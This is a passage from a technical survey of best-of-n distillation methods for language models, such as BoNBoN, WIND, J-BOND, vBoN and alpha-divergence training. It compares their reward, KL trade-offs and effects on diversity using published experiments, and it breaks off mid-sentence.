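The comparison included IPO and DPO at several values of β. It used win rate and two measures of unwanted change, average response length and estimated KL divergence from the reference policy.

BoNBoN had the best trade-off on both tasks. For the dialogue task, Gui and colleagues compare sample responses from models that all win about 85% of the time, close to the 88.9% that best-of-8 would reach. IPO and DPO could reach win rates comparable to BoNBoN's, but only by changing the responses much more, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. The estimated KL divergence often did not reflect these changes in length.

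Training on the best responses alone improved only marginally on the reference policy. Gui and colleagues attribute this to poor data efficiency. They evaluated the models after 20,000 steps at a single learning rate, so the result does not show how supervised training would perform with more steps or a higher rate.

At n = 8, multiplying β by 5 lowers the target gap from 18.15 to 3.6, and dividing it by 5 raises the gap to 91. In experiments, both changes led to either a substantially lower win rate or a much larger change in length. This supports 18.15 as a practical default, even though the loss does not have π_BoN as its minimizer. The 85% win rate is above the idealized minimizer's 81.4%, which suggests that the trained network had not converged to that policy. A network that shares parameters across prompts can learn general features of good responses from the pairs, so it may rank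 responses more finely than the loss requires.

### Faster WIND: a game over win rates

BoNBoN trains once on samples from a fixed reference policy, while iterated methods such as J-BOND keep updating the anchor policy. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what such iteration converges to. If every round pulls the policy back towards π_ref, the policy can converge to the equilibrium of a game instead of producing only the top-scoring responses.

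In this game, each of two policies maximizes the average log of the share of the other's responses that score no higher than its own, minus β·KL(π‖π_ref). The first term is the log-quantile reward with the opponent in place of the reference policy. At equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing alone.

Yang and colleagues then drop the logarithm, so that each policy maximizes its win rate against the other, and call the method WIND (win rate dominance). Dropping the logarithm makes estimation much easier, because one comparison with an opponent's response gives an unbiased estimate of the win rate. With the logarithm, a single lost comparison would give minus infinity, a problem that J-BOND avoids by using a reward of −log 16.

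The two games share a solution when β = 0, and Yang and colleagues prove that their solutions approach each other as β shrinks. However, their bound is very weak for realistic text. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely responses, one of which is best. The bound falls below 2, the largest possible total absolute difference between two distributions, only when β is less than about 0.0005. In a simulation with 20 prompts and 100 responses each, the solutions were already very close at β = 0.01, so the approximation can be much better than the theory guarantees.

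### WIND's regression losses

Each WIND update changes the policy according to

π_new(y) ∝ [π_t(y) · π_ref(y)^(βη) · exp(η·win(y))]^(1/(1+βη)),

where π_t is the current policy, η is the step size and win(y) is the probability that y beats a response from π_t. The update raises the probability of responses that win often and pulls the policy back towards the reference.

To carry it out, the developer draws two responses, y and y′, from the current policy and asks a reward model or another judge which is better. Let b be 1 if y wins, 0 if it loses and 1/2 for a tie. The squared loss trains the new policy's logit for y, meaning its log-probability before normalization, to match

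[φ_t(y) + βη·φ_ref(y) + η·b]/(1 + βη) + Z,

where φ_t and φ_ref are the logits of the current and reference policies, and Z is the same for all responses to a prompt.

A single value of b is a poor estimate of win(y), but the prediction that minimizes a squared loss is the average of b. If y beats 70% of the current policy's responses, that average is 0.7, so one opponent per response is enough. BoNBoN also uses a squared loss with a target that is wrong for most pairs, but its errors cancel only across all pairs. In WIND, the errors cancel for each response, so the loss has the intended minimizer if the model can represent it.

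Yang and colleagues derive two alternatives to the squared loss. Both rearrange the update to calculate the win probability implied by the new logits. The KL version compares this probability with the actual outcome b using cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The other version uses noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the model to distinguish real outcomes from random ones that equal 1 with a fixed probability. The formulas don't keep the implied probability between 0 and 1, so an implementation of the KL version would need to avoid taking logarithms of negative numbers. The convergence proof covers only the squared loss.

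None of these losses measures a distance to π_BoN for a particular n. The equilibrium is π_ref reweighted by exp(win(y)/β), where win(y) is now the win probability against the equilibrium policy itself. The developer controls how far the policy moves by choosing β instead of n.

### The comparison with J-BOND

Yang and colleagues compared WIND with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, a related self-play method that estimates win rates from several responses per prompt and has no KL penalty. All three methods trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations of 20,000 prompts each, using the same preference model. The table shows the scores after the first and third iterations. Scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (common sense) and MMLU (general knowledge) are percentages. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates conversations out of 10.

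| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-BOND variant, iteration 1 | 76.12 | 77.70 | 65.73 | 7.86 |
| J-BOND variant, iteration 3 | 76.12 | 77.36 | 65.83 | 7.78 |
| SPPO, iteration 1 | 75.44 | 79.80 | 65.65 | 8.03 |
| SPPO, iteration 3 | 74.91 | 80.86 | 65.60 | 7.91 |
| WIND, iteration 1 | 75.82 | 78.73 | 65.77 | 7.99 |
| WIND, iteration 3 | 77.18 | 79.31 | 65.87 | 8.20 |

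WIND finished ahead of the J-BOND variant on all four tests and improved between the first and third iterations on each. Its leads on GSM8K (about 14 of 1,319 problems) and MMLU (0.04 percentage points) are too small to mean much. Its leads on HellaSwag (1.95 points) and MT-Bench (0.42) are larger, although MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

The results are weak evidence about the choice of loss, partly because the methods also differ in how they sample responses and the J-BOND variant ran in code adapted from SPPO's. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, while the training rewarded responses that a preference model favored. Yang and colleagues do not report the reward each policy reached or its KL divergence from the reference, so WIND's higher scores could come from a better trade-off between the two or only from moving a different distance from the starting model.

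## Effects on reward: the direct comparisons

Five published experiments train a model towards a best-of-n distribution and compare the loss with alternatives. Sessa and colleagues ran the experiments on news summaries and conversation, and Amini and colleagues ran the ones on film reviews and Reddit posts. In the table, BoN-SFT is supervised training on best-of-n winners, which minimizes forward KL.

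| Task | Model trained | Methods compared | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | T5 | BOND with w = 0, 0.5 and 1 | 4, 8 and 16 |
| Conversation | Gemma 7B | J-BOND with w = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 2, with a moving anchor |
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | vBoN, BoN-SFT, BoNBoN, DPO and PPO | 1 to 600 |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia-2.8B | vBoN, BoNBoN, DPO and PPO | 100 for vBoN |
| Conversation | Gemma 7B | J-BOND and a modified vBoN | 2 with a moving anchor; 4 to 512 for vBoN |

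Only the news experiment and the test of five J-BOND weights change the divergence and nothing else. All five experiments are small by current standards, with the largest model having 7 billion parameters and dating from 2024. None used human judges. Except on the Reddit summaries, the reward model that guided training also scored the results, so a policy that exploited the reward model's flaws would look better.

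Several results concern the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy, KL(π‖π_ref). A policy can usually gain reward by moving further from π_ref, so comparing rewards alone favors whichever run moved furthest. A method has a better trade-off if it reaches a higher reward at the same KL.

### News summaries with three weights

XSum is a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Sessa and colleagues started with a version of T5, a small Google language model, that was already fine-tuned on this task. The reward model, another T5, estimated whether the article supported the summary's claims, not how well the summary was written.

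For each of n = 4, 8 and 16, Sessa and colleagues trained one policy on forward KL (w = 0), one on reverse KL (w = 1) and one on an equal mixture of the two. They estimated reward quantiles from 16 reference summaries per article during training and 32 during evaluation. They evaluated the policies every 500 training steps, according to the preprint.

Training on the mixture of forward and reverse KL lowered both divergences from π_BoN at all three values of n, while each policy trained on a single divergence did well mainly on that one. The mixture also raised the average log quantile about as much as reverse KL did and clearly more than forward KL did. The BOND paper presents these results as training curves, without a table of final values.

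How far forward KL lags depends partly on the measure. The average log quantile favors policies trained on the reverse KL loss because it is the reward in that loss. Two policies can differ in average log quantile and still have the same win rate. In the earlier example with two styles, the forward and reverse KL policies win equally often against the reference, but their average log quantiles are −0.63 and −0.55, respectively.

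A few very poor summaries can also account for much of such a gap. A policy that matched best-of-16 would have an average log quantile of −1/16, or about −0.06, while a summary at the tenth percentile has a log quantile of −2.30. If 5% of a policy's summaries were that poor, they alone would lower its average by about 0.12, roughly twice the size of the best-of-16 average. A tenth-percentile summary also has about a 3% chance of scoring below all 32 evaluation samples, which makes its estimated log quantile minus infinity. The averages therefore depend on how the evaluation treats summaries that score below every sample.

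The BOND paper is inconsistent about whether the reverse KL run used the plain quantile as its reward. If it did, the policy would have stayed some distance from π_BoN no matter how well training went.

Forward KL could have lagged because the T5 model could not represent the target, because the gradients were noisy, or because training was unfinished. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

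Sessa and colleagues then kept the equal mixture and changed the anchor. With a fixed anchor and n = 4, 8 or 16, the reward stopped rising early, soonest for the smallest n. When they replaced the anchor with the current policy every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising, faster with n = 4 than with n = 2. On this task, moving the anchor changed how far the policy moved from the reference, but the log quantile at a given KL from the reference was essentially the same for both kinds of run.

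### Five weights on Gemma 7B

The 2024 preprint of the BOND paper used only w = 0.5 for J-BOND. The published 2025 version adds a test of five weights on Gemma 7B, which Sessa and colleagues were training to be a better conversational assistant. The runs started from a policy already fine-tuned on similar prompts and used a large reward model and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The equal mixture had the best trade-off between reward and KL from the reference. According to Sessa and colleagues, mixtures also did better than either divergence alone. The evidence is again a set of curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

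With w = 0, J-BOND becomes repeated supervised training on the better of two responses, much like RAFT with K = 2 and a slowly changing source of samples. With w = 1, it becomes reinforcement learning with the −log 16 reward and a moving anchor.

It is tempting to conclude that the mixture won by combining mode-covering with mode-seeking, but at n = 2 the two losses hardly disagree about where to go. This is easiest to check at the start of training, for a softmax policy with many equally likely responses. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the continuous case it equals

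√(2n−1)/n,

which is 0.87 at n = 2, 0.66 at n = 4 and 0.35 at n = 16. Replacing log u with J-BOND's −log 16 reward raises the value at n = 2 to 0.97.

The mixture may have helped partly by reducing noise. Each prompt contributes only one training response at w = 0 (the better of the anchor's two) or w = 1 (the policy's own). Any weight in between trains on both responses, and averaging two noisy gradients that point in nearly the same direction gives a more reliable one. Giving the single-divergence runs twice as many training responses per prompt would test this explanation. Noise reduction may not fully explain the benefit, because the two gradients can differ more as the policy moves ahead of its anchor.

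Sessa and colleagues also compared J-BOND with ordinary reinforcement learning, using REINFORCE with KL penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. J-BOND had a better trade-off than all four runs. In addition to measuring the training reward, they used Google's Gemini model to compare each policy's answers with those of three open models, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better), and tested the policies on four standard benchmarks.

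| Evaluation | Ordinary RL | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6% | 31.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4% | 54.2% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.3% | 54.1% |

J-BOND scored higher on every row of the table, but its leads in Gemini's ratings are tiny. Its lead on GSM8K is substantial, at about 116 of 1,319 problems. Sessa and colleagues evaluated several checkpoints of each method and reported the best, which can favor a method whose results vary more. More importantly for the choice of divergence, the two methods differ in target, loss and anchor, so the table does not show whether the Jeffreys mixture caused the gains.

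### Film reviews

Amini and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on a simpler task. Their reference policy was GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. The policy completed a review from its first few words, and the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the result was positive. They trained on 5,000 prompts and tested on 512.

Each method had 32 or 33 runs, which differed in strength of training and random seed. Amini and colleagues plotted each run's win rate against its KL from the reference, then did the same for average reward. In each plot, they counted the runs on the Pareto front, meaning those for which no other run had both a better score and a lower KL.

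| Method | Share of the front by win rate | Share of the front by average reward |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

vBoN supplied half of both fronts, although best-of-n sampling itself remained better than any trained policy. The runner-up depended on the measure. DPO did well on win rate, possibly because it trains on comparisons, while PPO did better on average reward, which is what it maximizes.

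These shares don't measure margins, since a run that barely beats its neighbor counts as much as one far ahead. They may also come from few runs. The win-rate percentages would fit a front of only 24 runs, in which BoNBoN's 4% would be a single run. BoNBoN may have been further disadvantaged if the code used the inverted target gap printed in the vBoN paper.

The methods also learned from different amounts of data. DPO trained on comparisons among six responses per prompt and vBoN on only one response, which Amini and colleagues describe as a slight advantage for DPO. But vBoN also used the scores of 200 reference responses per prompt to estimate quantiles, which gave it much more information about how a response ranked.

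vBoN and PPO both minimize a reverse KL and differ only in the target, so their comparison concerns the log-quantile reward rather than the divergence. The comparison between the two directions of KL is in an appendix, where Amini and colleagues report on BoN-SFT. They trained 32 policies on best-of-n winners, with 16 values of n from 10 to 600, and found that these policies moved too far from the reference for the reward they gained.

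The choice of n prevented a comparison of BoN-SFT and vBoN at small KLs. A policy that exactly matched best-of-10, BoN-SFT's target, would have a KL of 1.40 from the reference. vBoN's runs included n = 2, 3, 4 and 8, whose targets have KLs between 0.19 and 1.20, and BoN-SFT had no runs with targets that close to the reference. The choice of n does not explain a poor trade-off at larger KLs, where the two methods did overlap.

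Supervised training on winners also did poorly in Gui and colleagues' experiments with n = 8, but for the opposite reason: the policy barely improved on the reference. Including the lag on XSum, forward KL did worse than the objectives it was compared with in three cases. The problems differed between cases, which suggests that the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice of n matter a great deal. None of the three experiments tuned all of these for supervised training.

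Forward KL can still be useful. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) describes supervised training of Gemma 2B on the best of 16 answers to competition mathematics problems. This improved the accuracy of best-of-n sampling from the trained model, but reinforcement learning that optimized the model for best-of-n sampling improved it more. The result doesn't rank the divergences, because the supervised training aimed instead to reproduce the best answers in a single sample.

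### Reddit summaries with a second reward model

In their larger experiment, Amini and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts. They used a reward model with 2.8 billion parameters for training and a separate one with 6.9 billion parameters to score the results. Using a separate model gives some protection against rewarding a policy for exploiting flaws in the first. Human ratings would give more, because two models trained to predict the same kind of preference can share the same mistakes.

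All the training posts came from two forums about relationships. Half of the test posts came from the same forums and half from others. Amini and colleagues sampled summaries at four temperatures, with three random seeds for each.

| Temperature | vBoN compared with PPO | DPO and BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.5 | vBoN clearly ahead in win rate and reward | Competitive |
| 0.75 and 1 | About equal | Much worse; rewards near or below the untrained policy's |

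Best-of-100 sampling had the highest win rates and average rewards at every temperature, and vBoN came closest. For most methods, the results hardly differed between familiar and unfamiliar forums.

At a temperature of 0.5, the larger reward model scored four summaries of a post about a couple stuck in a routine: 3.08 for the untrained policy's, 4.59 for PPO's, 6.79 for vBoN's and 9.18 for the best-of-100 summary. At 0.25, vBoN's summary of the same post scored 7.39 and the best-of-100 summary scored 7.14, so single examples can reverse the average ranking.

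vBoN may lead PPO only because it moved further from the reference model. Both methods used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, but PPO used it with raw scores and vBoN with log quantiles, which have a different scale, so the same coefficient can allow very different amounts of movement. The comparison covers win rates and rewards but not KL from the reference, so we can't tell whether this happened.

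The gap between vBoN and best-of-100 is also hard to interpret, because vBoN may have been trained toward a weaker target. As explained earlier, a coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to n = 21. Under the training reward, best-of-21 beats the reference in 95.5% of comparisons and best-of-100 does so in 99.0%. Part of the gap could come from that difference rather than from imperfect distillation.

The experiment supports the log-quantile reward over raw scores at low temperatures. It provides no evidence about how forward KL compares with reverse KL, because it included neither a BoN-SFT run nor a Jeffreys mixture.

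### J-BOND against a modified vBoN

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with vBoN on Gemma 7B, using n = 4, 8, 64, 128 and 512 for vBoN. Each vBoN run reached a reward and KL that depended on its n, while J-BOND's reward kept rising and it achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL. They attribute these results to both the moving anchor and the use of two divergences.

The experiment does not let us determine how much each contributed. J-BOND updates its anchor as the policy changes, while vBoN keeps its anchor fixed at π_ref. Dai and Du explain that repeated distillation can move a policy beyond the best-of-n distribution of the original reference, whereas training toward a single fixed target cannot.

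The choice of anchor, like the choice of divergence, can change the trade-off between reward and KL. In another test on Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues kept J-BOND's loss and changed only how the anchor moved. An anchor that moved 2% of the way towards the policy after each update gave the same reward as one copied from the policy every 50 steps, but at a much lower KL.

They also changed vBoN itself, replacing its quantile estimates with J-BOND's crude reward, the −log 16 penalty based on two reference responses. That reward imitates log u reasonably well when n = 2. At larger n it gives a different target, because the KL penalty coefficient of 1/(n−1) magnifies the error. Best-of-n multiplies reference probabilities by a factor proportional to u^(n−1), and the modified version by one proportional to

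16^(−(n−1)(1−u)²).

The table compares the two targets in the continuous case. Its last column gives the share of responses that would receive the penalty if the policy reached the modified target.

| n | Best-of-n win rate | Modified target's win rate | Responses penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 1 in 17 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 87.2% | 1 in 39 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 1 in 349 |
| 128 | 99.2% | 97.0% | 1 in 704 |
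| 512 | 99.8% | 98.5% | 1 in 2,834 |

At n = 512, the modified target wins about as often as best-of-66, with a KL of 3.25 compared with 3.20. A policy that reached the target would therefore have only a slightly worse trade-off between win rate and KL than best-of-66.

The target is hard to reach. Close to the target for n = 512, only about one in 22 batches of 128 responses would contain a penalized response, and all the other responses would receive the same reward of zero. In J-BOND, the anchor moves along with the policy, so penalties stay frequent. A policy identical to its anchor receives the penalty on one response in three, and a policy that matches the anchor's best-of-2 distribution receives it on one in six. The crude reward therefore suits J-BOND much better than it suits vBoN, whichever divergence each method uses.

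The J-BOND run with w = 1 is a fairer baseline because it also uses only reverse KL but has the moving anchor and the frequent signal. The test of five weights includes that run, so that test is better evidence about the effect of the divergence.

A later experiment instead isolates the effect of a moving target by comparing two versions that both use reverse KL. In *Beyond Static Best-of-N*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend lists of CDs, games or books. One version used vBoN's lower bound L with quantiles estimated from 128 fixed reference lists. The other used their own method, BLADE, which adds the policy's 16 latest lists to the estimate, usually with a reduced weight, so that the quantiles keep distinguishing between good lists as the policy improves.

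The lists were scored with NDCG@5, which is higher when relevant items appear near the top of the first five. On the CD data, the starting policy scored 0.0283, the version with fixed quantiles 0.0333 and BLADE 0.0410. Changing the target while keeping the divergence therefore more than doubled the gain from training. The fixed version also scored lower than best-of-2, which samples two lists from the starting policy and keeps the better one, and which scored 0.0380.

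BLADE's advantage over fixed quantiles was smaller on the book and game data. On the book data, it raised NDCG@5 from 0.0588 to 0.0618. On the game data, BLADE trained on NDCG beat fixed quantiles on NDCG@5 but was worse on the other three accuracy measures, while BLADE trained on recall was slightly better on all four.

BLADE's training algorithm also makes n hard to interpret. It divides the rewards in each group of responses by their standard deviation, which cancels the factor n−1 in front of the log quantile. The strength of training then depends on the separate KL penalty, and the resulting policy may not match best-of-n for the stated n.

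### Newer comparisons with other targets

Sessa and colleagues' test of five weights appears to be the latest published comparison of forward KL, reverse KL and their mixture on a best-of-n target. Yang and colleagues trained a J-BOND variant on Llama-3-8B but did not train a version with only one of the divergences. Several 2026 papers compared divergences on other targets and disagree about which is best.

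*B-OPSD* (2026) describes training a model to match the predictions it makes when it can also see a short brief about the problem. In tests with Qwen3-1.7B, forward KL gave the best results. With regularly updated briefs, the model solved 57.5% of problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition after training with forward KL, 54.2% with reverse KL and 52.9% with Jensen–Shannon divergence. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so unlike either KL it is always finite.

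*DOPD* (2026), which also studies training one model on another's predictions, found that Jensen–Shannon divergence did better than both forward and reverse KL. The paper notes that this differs from some earlier findings.

These results do not carry over easily to best-of-n. The teacher supplies exact next-token probabilities, so training does not require estimating reward quantiles. The losses also compare predictions one token at a time, on text generated by the model being trained. Forward KL in this setting therefore differs from KL(π_BoN‖π), which averages over complete responses from the target.

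Results from simulated robots give a clearer warning about mixtures. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) compares learning rules derived from different divergences. Reverse KL helped most on a running task and forward KL on a pushing task. Averaging their gradients equally, as a Jeffreys mixture does, gave results close to the worse of the two on both tasks, while Jensen–Shannon divergence came closer to the better.

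## Effects on diversity

The previous section compared policies by reward and distance from π_ref, neither of which measures how varied their responses are. A policy's responses can be less varied than π_ref's for three reasons: selecting the best of n responses narrows the target distribution, the divergence can favour a policy narrower than the target when the policy can't match it exactly, and repeated rounds of training change the target.

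Most of the evidence below comes from mathematics and formal proofs and uses targets other than π_BoN. Within best-of-n distillation, vBoN's large lead over DPO and BoNBoN at high sampling temperatures is only indirect evidence about diversity, because it shows that vBoN gave less probability to poor responses but not that its good responses were more varied.

### Measures of diversity

Entropy is the easiest measure to record during training. Researchers usually average it over tokens, so it measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It rises when the model has several good ways to continue, but also when the model spreads probability over poor continuations.

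A second approach is to sort responses into kinds and measure how evenly they are spread across them. The Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σp_i², where p_i is the share of responses of kind i, is the chance that two randomly picked responses are of different kinds. This approach requires a sensible definition of a kind, which is easier to give for proofs than for conversation.

The third measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Given m attempts of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

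pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k).

With a large k, pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve at all, which is often called its coverage. It does not measure variety among correct answers, since a model that always gives the same correct proof for a problem scores 100% on that problem for every k.

### What selection removes by itself

If a response's reward is unrelated to its probability under π_ref, best-of-n selection lowers entropy by exactly KL(π_BoN‖π_ref), which is log n − (n−1)/n in the continuous case. The exponential of entropy gives an effective number of responses, and the last column shows how much selection reduces it.

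| n | Entropy lost | Effective number of responses divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 24 |

This loss is small for long text. A 100-token response with an average entropy of 0.5 per token has a total entropy of 50, and best-of-16 removes less than 4% of it. Selection can raise entropy if the reward favors responses that π_ref rarely produces, such as long ones.

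Best-of-n selection cannot lower pass@k when the reward is correctness. If one draw from the reference policy π_ref solves a problem with probability p, one draw from π_BoN succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)^n, and k draws succeed with probability 1 − (1−p)^(nk). A policy that matched best-of-4 would therefore solve as many problems in 64 attempts as π_ref does in 256. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its reference model in the same number of attempts, the cause must be how training approached π_BoN.

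### Between forward and reverse KL in theorem proving

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing the divergence while keeping the target fixed. Their target is the filtered model introduced earlier, which keeps only π_ref's passing responses and is the limit of π_BoN for pass-or-fail rewards.

They used the α-divergences, a family that runs continuously from one KL to the other. For a policy π, a target p and α between 0 and 1,

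D_α(π, p) = [1 − Σ_y π(y)^α · p(y)^(1−α)] / (α(1−α)).

This divergence approaches the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL as α approaches 1. Because it blends the distributions inside the sum, rather than adding the two divergences as the Jeffreys mixture does, it stays finite for every α below 1, even though the reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite.

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into two parts. If P is the policy's pass rate and π_pass is the policy restricted to passing responses,

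D_α(π, p) = (1 − P^α)/(α(1−α)) + P^α · D_α(π_pass, p).

The first part penalizes failures, and the second penalizes wrong proportions among passing responses. Suppose a problem has two equally likely correct proofs. The policy fails 10% of the time and otherwise always returns the same proof.

| Part of the divergence | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Failing 10% of the time | 0.14 | 100 |
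| Dropping one of the two proofs | 2.11 | 0.62 |

The lost proof matters about fifteen times as much as the failures when α = 0.25, but at α = 0.999 the failures matter 160 times as much as the lost proof, so training mostly raises the pass rate.

The training reward has the same property. Leaving out a constant factor, it is (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1. A failing response always gets −1. At α = 0, a correct response that is half as likely as it should be gets 1, and one that is twice as likely gets −0.5. At α = 0.999, both get almost 0, so the reward barely favours the response that the policy produces too rarely. When α is small, the reward for rare responses can be very large, so Kruszewski and colleagues capped it at 10.

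The experiments trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The data were about 10,000 solvable problems, with 200 held out for testing. Each model made 256 attempts per test problem. Premise entropy measures the variety of earlier theorems that a model's attempts use. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt.

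| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6% | 82.5% | 2.74 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |

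Moving towards reverse KL raised the success rate of single attempts by about ten points and lowered coverage by seven points, or 14 of the 200 problems. Models trained near reverse KL solved many medium-difficulty problems easily, but could no longer solve some hard ones that the starting model could. At α = 0.25, the model lost the ability to solve only three problems. Premise entropy fell steeply only above α = 0.9, so training behaves much like forward KL over most of the range.

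These results show a trade-off, but they don't fully separate the effect of the divergence's direction from the effect of how far each policy moved. GRPO with β = 0.1 also minimizes a reverse KL. In theory, its target policy solves a problem with a 50% starting pass rate more than 99.99% of the time, which makes it nearly the same as the filtered model. Yet this run kept almost as much coverage as α = 0, probably because it also stopped at a pass@1 of about 61%, far from its target. Among runs with a pass@1 near 70%, coverage varied irregularly, from 86.0% at α = 0.96 to 81.5% at α = 0.97 and 83.5% at α = 0.98, so differences of two or three points between neighboring settings mean little.

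Kruszewski and colleagues also ask whether the divergence matters because an imperfect policy has a different optimum under each loss or because training takes a different path. To find out, they propose starting with a small α and raising it during training. If the policy then kept more diversity than one trained at a high α throughout, that would show that the path matters.

### Entropy relative to the target

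For forward KL, the effect on entropy follows an exact rule. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that when training has converged,

entropy of the trained model = entropy of the target + remaining forward KL,

averaged over the token positions in the training data.

The proof uses the last layer of a language model, which multiplies its input by a set of weights to produce one logit per token. At a minimum of the loss, scaling all these weights slightly up or down cannot reduce the loss, so the average logit must be the same under the target as under the model. The cross-entropy and the model's entropy differ only in which distribution is used to average the logits, so they must be equal. The forward KL is the cross-entropy minus the target's entropy, so it equals the model's entropy minus the target's entropy.

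The earlier two-style example follows the same rule, because the forward KL policy's entropy of 1.314 equals the target's entropy of 0.796 plus the remaining divergence of 0.518. Zucchet and Linderman also found that the rule holds closely for OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on the data each model last trained on.

A policy trained to convergence on best-of-n winners with supervised learning is never less varied than its target, measured on the winning responses. It can still be less varied than π_ref, because the target itself is less varied than π_ref. The guarantee also applies only to the data used in training. If training makes many passes over one stored winner per prompt, the effective target puts all its probability on that response and has zero entropy.

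Reverse KL has no such guarantee. It usually lowers entropy below the target's, because the policy avoids tokens that the target makes unlikely. However, reverse KL also includes a bonus for the policy's entropy. If the target is spread over many tokens, or the policy has too little capacity to imitate it, that bonus dominates and entropy rises above the target's. Zucchet and Linderman saw this switch in a small simulated model with a 64-token vocabulary when they gave it too many contexts to learn or made the target more diffuse. The two-style example is another exception, since its reverse KL policy had an entropy of 1.302.

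In experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised average entropy above the teacher's. Qwen3-0.6B-Base was trained to imitate three larger Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using each divergence with text written by either the student or the teacher. In every combination, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Text from the student gave slightly higher entropy than text from the teacher, but this effect was only a third to a half as large as that of the divergence. Each combination was run only once, but the results were consistent across all of them, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

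The forward KL result applies directly to best-of-n distillation, because the forward KL between whole responses is the sum of the token-level divergences along the target's responses. The reverse KL result applies less directly, because vBoN's gradient also includes the effect of early tokens on which contexts the policy reaches later. The token-level training in these experiments omits that effect.

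### Forward KL within a group of samples

Forward KL requires samples from the target, but reasoning models usually learn from their own samples. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute, distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO). For each problem, the policy generates eight responses, and DMPO builds two distributions over those eight. One is the target, which is proportional to exp(15·r), where r is the reward. The other represents the policy and is proportional to the exponential of each response's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the squared difference between the two distributions to the usual GRPO loss.

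The squared difference replaces forward KL, which could produce very large gradients. The squared difference can preserve a good response only if the policy still sometimes generates it, so it cannot recover solutions that the policy no longer generates.

Li and colleagues tested the method on ten kinds of graph problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. These problems have many valid solutions of very different quality. The researchers measured how often a model found a valid solution and how good its solutions were relative to a standard algorithm's, scoring invalid solutions as zero.

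| Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with | Valid solutions | Quality | Quality with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% | 58.3% |

With 16 attempts, both models found a valid solution to at least 96% of the problems, but DMPO's solutions were better. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO keeps repeating similar mediocre solutions. It is unclear how much DMPO gained from extra attempts, because the analysis of repeated attempts lists its single-attempt quality as 25.9%, not 43.1%. On six mathematics benchmarks, a different base model averaged 44.5% with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO.

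DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, although the method was meant to preserve diversity. Li and colleagues interpret GRPO's higher entropy as confusion, which fits the drop in its response length from about 600 tokens to fewer than 200. DMPO's lower entropy may also be due to its very demanding target. If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the target makes it 4.5 times as likely within the group. To match this, the policy's average log-probability per token would need to be 1.5 higher for the better response. Over 400 tokens, that would make the whole response e^600 times as likely. The added loss may therefore strengthen the preference for high rewards as much as it preserves diversity.

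### Repeated rounds

Each round of best-of-n distillation narrows the target further. Three rounds with n = 4, each matched perfectly, are equivalent to best-of-64 and would remove 3.17 from the entropy. Each further round would remove about log 4 = 1.39 more. Responses with equal rewards would keep their original proportions throughout.

Real training doesn't fit each target exactly, and the proportions then change too. Suppose the reward is pass-or-fail and the developer draws fresh samples before every gradient step, training on those that pass. The target is the current policy restricted to passing responses. At that moment, the gradient of the forward KL is

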